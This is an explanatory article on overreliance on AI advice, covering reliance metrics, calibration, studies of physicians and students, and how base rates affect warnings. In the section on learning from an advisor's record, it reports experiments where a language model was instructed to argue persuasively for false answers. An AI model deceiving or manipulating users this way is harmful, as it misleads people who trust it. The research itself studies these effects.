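# Overreliance on AI confidence signals and habituation to repeated warnings

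## How people take advice from AI, and how reliance is measured

AI systems such as chatbots, diagnostic tools and coding assistants are often right and sometimes wrong, so users have to decide each time how much to trust an answer. Developers try to help by adding signals of reliability, such as a line of small print, a cautious phrase, a percentage or a request for permission. People may misread these signals and follow a wrong answer when they could have done better on their own, which researchers call overreliance. They may also stop reading the signals. One cause is habituation, a decline in response due to repetition.

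Concern about overreliance predates chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace it to research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished "misuse" (relying on a machine too much) from "disuse" (relying on it too little). The methods for measuring reliance come from research on how people take advice from each other, a topic in psychology.

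### The advice-taking experiment

Most studies of reliance use some version of a design that psychologists call the judge–advisor system, which *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A person, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees the answer of someone else, the "advisor", and then answers again. The classic questions have numerical answers, such as the calories in a dish, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. AI research uses the same design with a machine as the advisor.

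Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical reliance experiment. Each of their 200 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each judgement, participants saw the AI's prediction, in some cases with an explanation, and could change their answer. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave participants advice from the language model GPT-4o on two kinds of task. Participants answered five-option logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated by eye how many objects were in photographed jars (403 chickpeas in one, 856 jellybeans in the other).

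The two-step design asks for a first answer because it is the only record of what the person would have done without the AI. This makes the experiment less realistic, since plenty of people open a chatbot before they have thought about the question at all. Some experiments therefore use a one-step design, which shows the advice together with the question. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the two-step design in 20 and the one-step design in 4 (a few used both). Bo and colleagues defend the two-step design because paid online participants have no stake in the task and, without giving a first answer, may rely on the AI more than they otherwise would. That seems fair for people who are already working on a problem, but the design may well understate reliance among those who go straight to the chatbot.

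Researchers in these experiments usually give participants far more wrong advice than a real system would, because they need enough errors to study. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI classified 86% of reviews correctly, but it had misclassified half of the 16 reviews each participant saw. Bo and colleagues also deliberately mixed good and bad advice. The share of participants who end up with a wrong answer therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

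Studies also differ in how much feedback they give participants. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had people estimate the mix of orange and blue in a moving display and revealed the true proportion after every round, so that participants could learn how good the machine was. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews. People can learn from experience that a warning is usually a false alarm only if they sometimes find out whether it was one.

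### Signals that come with an answer

A confidence signal is anything shown with an AI answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. The crudest is the *standing disclaimer*, a fixed message such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" that appears regardless of the answer's quality. A *verbal hedge* is part of the answer's wording, such as "I am not confident the answer is X". A *percentage* expresses confidence as a number, as when a chatbot adds "80%" to its reply.

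*Highlighted words* mark the doubtful parts of a text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Bo and colleagues coloured a token pink if the logarithm of its probability fell below −0.5 (a probability of about 61%) and a stronger red if it fell below −1 (about 37%). The colours show the probability the model assigned to each token, not whether the sentence is true, so a rare but correct name can turn red.

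In an *abstention*, the system declines to give advice on a case. For example, a chatbot might say it does not know which American television station first broadcast an obscure Canadian reality series. In an *approval request*, an AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, asks a person for permission to take an action. A coding agent about to delete a folder might stop and show two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny". The request usually carries no estimate of whether the action is a mistake, so the person has to judge that.

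Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, distinguish *model confidence*, a probability that researchers extract from the model, from *human confidence*, a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities and have to judge by the wording, which can sound sure even when the probability is low.

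### Calibration and discrimination

The quality of a confidence signal has two measures that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that level. For example, if a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

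A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the same example with 60% and add that a model that hedges every answer equally provides no signal either. The textbook treatment in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists constant confidence among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

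Suppose a second system is also right on 80 answers out of 100. It marks 80 of its answers "95%", and 76 of those are right. It marks the other 20 "20%", and 4 of those are right. This system is also perfectly calibrated, because 76 out of 80 is 95% and 4 out of 20 is 20%. But a user with time to check only 20 answers can check the low-rated ones and find 16 of the 20 errors. With the first system, 20 checks would find 4 errors on average.

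Researchers put numbers on both properties, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out the usual ones. *Expected calibration error* is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

ECE = average of | share right at confidence p − p |

Both systems score 0, the ideal. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve). If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The "always 80%" system scores exactly 0.5, since every pair is a tie. The second system has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,216 of them and ties in 368, so the AUC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600, or 0.875.

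A system can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be far too confident in the wrong ones. An example is a system that puts 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. A computer could use the one-point difference to tell them apart, but a human reader would see two very high numbers and believe both.

Calibration and discrimination can also be measured in people. Steyvers and colleagues treat a participant's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right as a confidence score, and compare it with the model's on both measures. The difference shows how much of the model's information is lost before it reaches the reader.

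### Trust, verification and reliance

Researchers distinguish reliance from trust, though the two are much the same in everyday speech. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly the belief that the advisor will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a bank customer may distrust an advisor and still decide that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the advisor in general but turn down a particular recommendation. People also rely on AI to save time or effort, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and neither reason requires much trust.

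*Verification*, meaning checking the answer against another source, is also separate. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, break the process into scepticism (seeing that an answer might need checking), verification and reliance, and they distinguish attempted from successful verification. A traveller who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds might doubt the reply, look up the policy page, misread it, and book the ticket anyway. The traveller was sceptical and tried to verify the answer, but failed and still relied on it. Somebody else might reject a correct answer without checking it.

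These distinctions affect how much a study can prove. Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, and Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's reported trust did not match what they did. According to Blanchard and colleagues, nearly every study in this area records reliance, but few directly measure scepticism or checking. Experiments often record only that people gave up a wrong answer after seeing a warning, which doesn't show whether the warning made them check or they simply became more stubborn.

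### Putting reliance into numbers

Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

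If someone guesses 500 jellybeans, sees the AI's figure of 900, and settles on 600, they have moved 100 of the 400 toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 100 / 400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is below 0 if the person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. These values can be extreme when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in a study by Bo and colleagues started at 600, saw advice of 544, and ended on 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded such outliers.

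Love and colleagues note that a mean of 0.3 on this measure could come from people who always move three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. If the AI's advice had been 2,000 jellybeans and the guesser had again moved a quarter of the way, the final answer would have been 875, much closer to the true count of 856 than the 600 that sensible advice produced.

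For questions with right and wrong answers, the definitions are these. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. *Underreliance* is rejecting right advice that would have improved the decision. *Appropriate reliance* is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues turn this into two rates:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched to it) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

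relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person kept the answer) / (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and neither is very informative alone. A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

The table shows how two invented people, Anna and Ben, each handle 20 hotel reviews. The AI is right on 14 of the 20 for each person.

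| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 9 | 13 |
| wrong | right | right (switched) | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong (kept) | 1 | 1 |
| right | wrong | right (kept) | 1 | 1 |
| right | wrong | wrong (switched) | 3 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | 5 |

Anna was wrong while the AI was right on five reviews, and she switched on four, so her relative AI reliance is 4/5, or 0.8. She was right while the AI was wrong on four reviews and kept her answer on one, so her relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25. She followed the wrong advice on the other three, a rate of 0.75, so she takes bad advice almost as readily as good. Bo and colleagues found that their signals tended to lower reliance on both good and bad advice. They divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Anna's ratio is 0.8 / 0.75,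 or about 1.07, where 1 would mean that the quality of the advice made no difference to her.

Ben never changed an answer, yet his final answers match the AI's on 18 of 20 reviews, and so do Anna's. Splitting the agreement by whether the AI was right does not distinguish them, because both end up agreeing with 13 of the 14 right recommendations and 5 of the 6 wrong ones. Both finish with 14 correct answers. Without the first column, nobody could tell that the AI led Anna to abandon three correct answers and had no effect on Ben. Agreement with the AI, which eight of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis report, therefore cannot reveal overreliance.

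It is also why Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice match. This leaves only nine of Anna's decisions and two of Ben's, so each of his scores (0 and 1) rests on a single review. It also excludes two reviews on which Anna and the AI made the same mistake, which a quick check might have caught. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, which would give Anna five cases instead of three.

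When a question has more than two options, a person can switch from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer that the AI suggested. Bo and colleagues count this as overreliance because the person gained nothing by following the AI. The formula for relative self-reliance above does not count it, so rates from the two papers are not quite comparable.

Schemmer and colleagues set a separate, demanding test of whether reliance was good enough overall: the person and AI together must beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Anna fails this test, because she got 13 answers right by herself and 14 with help, and the AI also got 14 by itself. She would have got 18 if she had switched to the AI's answer whenever she was wrong and it was right, and kept her own otherwise. How close a person can get to that score depends on whether they can recognise a pattern in the AI's errors. If they can't,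 their best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Choosing case by case helps only if something marks the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. A confidence signal could do this if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

All of these measures require a question with a known answer, one piece of advice and a clear moment of decision. Conversations with chatbots often have none of the three. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who go back and forth over many turns, use one paragraph and discard the next, or ask for career advice that has no correct answer. The researchers suggest other evidence for such cases, such as how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft, how often users click through to sources, and whether they reach their goal.

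## How often people follow wrong AI advice and reject right advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same people followed wrong AI advice and rejected right advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. After each answer, the physicians saw the reply from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

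In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the original answer in 31, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. The physicians therefore made each type of error in just over a third of the cases where it was possible. But they lost 61 correct answers by rejecting right advice and only 17 by following wrong advice, because CORA was right much more often than wrong. Based on these counts, CORA alone would have scored about 87.5%, and the physicians would have gained five points on average by copying its every answer.

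The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. They followed right advice 76.9% of the time when they saw support in at least one source and 34% of the time when they saw none. They rejected wrong advice 34.8% and 92% of the time, respectively, but these two rates come from just 23 and 25 cases. The direction of influence is also unclear, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

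### Learning from an advisor's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to trust an AI system by using it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

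The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the fourth experiment) that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the AI advisor after that conversation.

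| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Participant's confidence on the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | high | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | no | high | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | yes | high | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 psychology students, used a fifth question that the participant had been unsure about. Students relied less on an advisor with a bad record when they received feedback on the correct answers, but the record made no difference without feedback. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their answers, which makes the 61% less striking.

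The third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, gave the advisor a harder task. On the fifth question, it had to argue against the correct answer that each student had given with the most confidence (95% on average). It persuaded 48% of the students who had seen it argue for four wrong answers without being told that those answers were wrong. The corresponding figure for the advisor with the perfect record was 38%, which is not significantly different.

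About half of these students saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is A". These hints were much less persuasive than conversation. With feedback, 25% of students followed hints from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So a good record helped even when the advisor gave no arguments.

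The fifth piece of advice in the third experiment was always wrong, so every figure in those two rows is a rate of overreliance. Feedback reduced overreliance on the advisor with the bad record (21% instead of 48%) but increased it for the one with the good record (67% instead of 38%). Participants had learned how reliable each advisor was on average, but they could not use that to identify which answer was the exception.

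People without feedback did notice some errors. When the advisor disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they changed their minds and accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. However, they didn't carry this resistance into the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In the first experiment, participants who had received four corrections rated the always-wrong advisor only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them still sided with it. Because the question had two options, participants who had fully learned that the advisor was always wrong would have picked the one it didn't recommend.

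The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisors in a sample of 263 American adults recruited online. In the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Trust in AI thus started high, and experience mainly lowered it when the advisor made mistakes.

The experimental conditions were fairly artificial. Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university, averaging about 21 years old, and nobody earned money for correct answers. The questions were so tricky that students got about half of them right, the same as guessing. All five conversations took place in one session, and the AI was deliberately arguing as well as it could for a falsehood, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental. The feedback was also unusually good.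 Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was sound. People's chances to learn from experience in ordinary use are therefore probably closer to those in the condition without feedback.

### Wrong advice in medicine and everyday tasks

Training, like experience, may not protect people from wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9%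 for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the score covers all six cases and the harm was confined to the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about twice the overall gap. That's a large effect for people who had just taken a course on AI's mistakes. The trial had no group without the course and no group without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether physicians did better or worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone.

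Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and checked how many ended up in participants' finished work. The 77 participants used the chatbot for three tasks: a quiz (for example, ranking items by their usefulness for survival on the moon), a summary of an article, and a travel plan. The researchers recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying as they worked.

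Participants who let few of the chatbot's errors through tended to read the task carefully first and edit the text they pasted. Those who let many through skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the false claim anyway. This is a weak check because the reply comes from the source in doubt. The study's design encouraged this reliance to some extent, because Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish.

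The largest of these studies, Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 members of the UK public ten medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group.

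The scores don't establish overreliance, because a participant could fail by believing a wrong answer, ignoring a right one, or leaving an important symptom out of the question. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a warning about unreliable answers would lead people to ignore more right ones. The models are also old, although better models alone would not fix a badly described symptom.

### Rejecting right advice

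Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to follow good advice from machines. Ibrahim and colleagues list several causes of underreliance, including people's memories of a system's past errors and overconfidence in their own ability. Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's.

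Both tendencies seem to be present in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants at first followed the AI much more than the human advisors, which looks like appreciation, but they also penalised it more for its errors. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants when its record was perfect and 55% when it was mixed, compared with 51% and 45% for the human advisors. A preference for machines may not fully explain these results, because the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics. Humans and AI were both labelled "advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI correctly guessed what it was.

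The best-known sign of underreliance among physicians is an experiment in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 physicians a set of written cases and let half of the physicians use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore gained very little of its advantage, though it is unclear from the scores whether they saw its good answers and rejected them or never asked the right questions.

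Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

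For questions with a fixed set of answers, a little bookkeeping connects this to reliance:

accuracy together − accuracy of AI alone = (share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person ends up right) − (share where the AI is right and the person ends up wrong)

If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person must have overruled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. For every hundred reviews, participants therefore rejected right advice four more times than they corrected wrong advice. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so participants must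 have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative, and all are now outdated. But the same researchers have since automated the analysis, using AI agents to find and code new experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and reports nearly the same result: people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters test the AI alone. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts the result in a particular workplace.

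In the 2024 analysis, humans and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse in experiments that showed participants the AI's confidence than in experiments that did not. That comparison pools signals that separated right answers from wrong ones with signals that didn't, so it is weak evidence of what a good signal could achieve.

### What the error rates depend on

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that people rely too much on AI. Chanda's physicians lost more by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, while the Pakistani physicians were clearly misled. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from who took part, how sure they were, and how often the experimenters made the AI wrong.

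Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

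Beginners also have the most to gain. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that, of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students benefited most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so feeling influenced did not indicate whether the influence was good. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder.

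Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that participants who were 50% confident were about as easy to talk into a false answer as a true one. When participants were 90% confident, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth. Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was right, since those who were confidently wrong remained easy to correct. People are least protected from false answers on the questions they are most likely to bring to a chatbot, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

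The share of wrong advice affects the results even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose people follow right advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time, as Chanda's physicians did, and that there are 100 disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right. If the AI is right in 78 of them, as CORA was, people change about 50 wrong answers to right ones and about 8 right answers to wrong ones. If an experimenter adds errors so that the AI is right in only 30, they correct about 19 answers and make about 25 wrong. An experimenter would report that AI helps physicians in the first case and misleads them in the second.

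The studies' results roughly fit this arithmetic. The Pakistani trial altered half of the cases, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used an AI system whose errors were not planted by researchers. In 5,264 assisted readings, they corrected a wrong diagnosis 477 times and lost accuracy 32 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

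Evidence from real patients also gives no sign of widespread harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where only some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had this help and 2.0% of the other patients, with no significant difference after adjustment, and an independent review found no safety problem. The trial didn't measure how often clinicians followed wrong advice, and treatment failures were so rare that it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

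### When following unchecked advice is reasonable

Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people have limited time and attention, and will accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can spare. Whether that's a mistake depends on what a check would achieve. Roughly, a check is worth making if

chance the answer is wrong × chance a check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

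Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of its errors. A check prevents an error 4% of the time, so it's worth doing only if an error would waste more than 250 minutes of the user's time or do equivalent harm. By that standard, it's sensible to trust the chatbot on a museum's opening hours but reckless to trust it on a drug dose. The calculation leaves out the chance that a check wrongly overturns a right answer, which would make checking less worthwhile.

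A person who follows this rule will sometimes be wrong, and an experimenter will record each of those cases as overreliance. Someone who copied all of CORA's answers would have scored zero for relative self-reliance but still beaten the average physician in the study. The students who trusted the advisor with the perfect record also had some reason to doubt themselves when it contradicted them, because in two of the first four conversations it had corrected them on questions where they were confidently wrong. Rates of overreliance therefore include reasonable decisions that turned out wrong as well as carelessness.

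This defence is weakest in its first term, because users rarely know how often the system is wrong. The experiments without feedback suggest that they won't find out just by using it, and a chatbot that is excellent at one subject may be poor at another. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing some skill at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable at a narrow task, but that people can't assume the same reliability from language models across everything they ask them. Past accuracy is also a poor guide if someone has instructed the system to mislead. After the first experiment, participants who had dealt with the always-wrong advisor thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

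Someone who checks one AI answer in ten also gets a rough idea of the error rate, which is the feedback that participants in the second experiment lacked. But the error rate doesn't identify which of the other nine answers are wrong. For that, the user needs information about the particular case, and limited evidence suggests that such information helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice, though the trial can't separate the effect of the case ratings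 from that of the general accuracy figure.

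## What a warning can tell its reader

A warning on a particular answer, such as the traffic lights shown to the 72 physicians, is informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. How informative it is also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Researchers worked out the formulas for alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants decades before chatbots, and the same formulas apply to AI answers.

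### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and predictive value

The standard framework is signal detection theory, which describes how to tell a signal from noise. Suppose a checking program gives every AI answer a suspicion score. Wrong answers tend to score higher, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Wherever the designer sets the threshold for a warning, the program will probably miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones.

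A user who sees a warning wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. This is the warning's *predictive value*, the share of warnings that are justified. It depends partly on the *hit rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that trigger a warning, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of right answers that trigger one. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can form an impression of the predictive value from experience, but not of the two underlying rates.

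Predictive value depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all answers that are wrong. If the base rate is b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, then a fraction b × h of all answers are wrong and flagged, and a fraction (1 − b) × f are right and flagged. Dividing the justified warnings by all warnings gives Bayes' rule:

predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

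Suppose a warning catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 answers if the AI improves and the warning stays the same.

| | 100 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Total warnings | 260 | 212 |
| Predictive value | 31% | 7.5% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 4 of 788 (0.5%) |

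The AI now makes a fifth as many errors, but the number of warnings has fallen only a little, because most warnings were on right answers and the AI now gives more right answers. A warning is four times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds of an error by four. Before the AI improved, a warning raised those odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance of error. Now it raises them from 1 to 49 to 4 to 49, which is 7.5%.

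The last row of the table matters because people also draw conclusions when no warning appears. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes *compliance*, acting on a warning, from *reliance*, assuming that all is well without one (here called reliance on silence, to avoid confusion with reliance on AI). As the AI in the example improves, a warning becomes a weaker reason to comply, and silence becomes safer to rely on.

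### Why rare errors make for poor warnings

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed that a warning's predictive value is often low, even with a very sensitive detector and a strict threshold, because dangerous conditions are usually very rare. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, added that skilled operators lower the base rate further by preventing most faults, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false. Similarly, as an AI improves, a larger share of the warnings attached to its answers are false.

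The effect is easy to overlook when a warning has done well in tests, because testers usually include plenty of errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models spot fabricated or inaccurate references in a set where 54% of the entries were bad. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones, so about 71% of its flags were justified. If only 2% of references were bad, 4% of its flags would be justified. At that same 2% rate, the share would be about 11% for Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 91% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones. It would be about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed more than half of the bad entries but wrongly flagged only 5% of the good ones. When errors are rare, a low false-alarm rate increases the share of justified flags more than a high hit rate does.

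These projections assume that the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one case in which such a prediction was close to the measured result. A detector's flags were 100% and 91% correct on two sets of data in which most cases were positive. On a third set, where 10.5% were positive, only 18.3% of its flags were correct, compared with the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule.

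The assumption is less likely to hold for an AI that improves, since it may stop making obvious mistakes first. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether language models notice errors in medical physics calculations. It projects its results to a setting where 1% of calculations are wrong, but it measured the rates on a test set where half the items contained a planted error, usually a large one. If the errors that remain are subtler, a warning will catch a smaller share of them. In the example above, a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 50% would lower the predictive value from 7.5% to about 5%.

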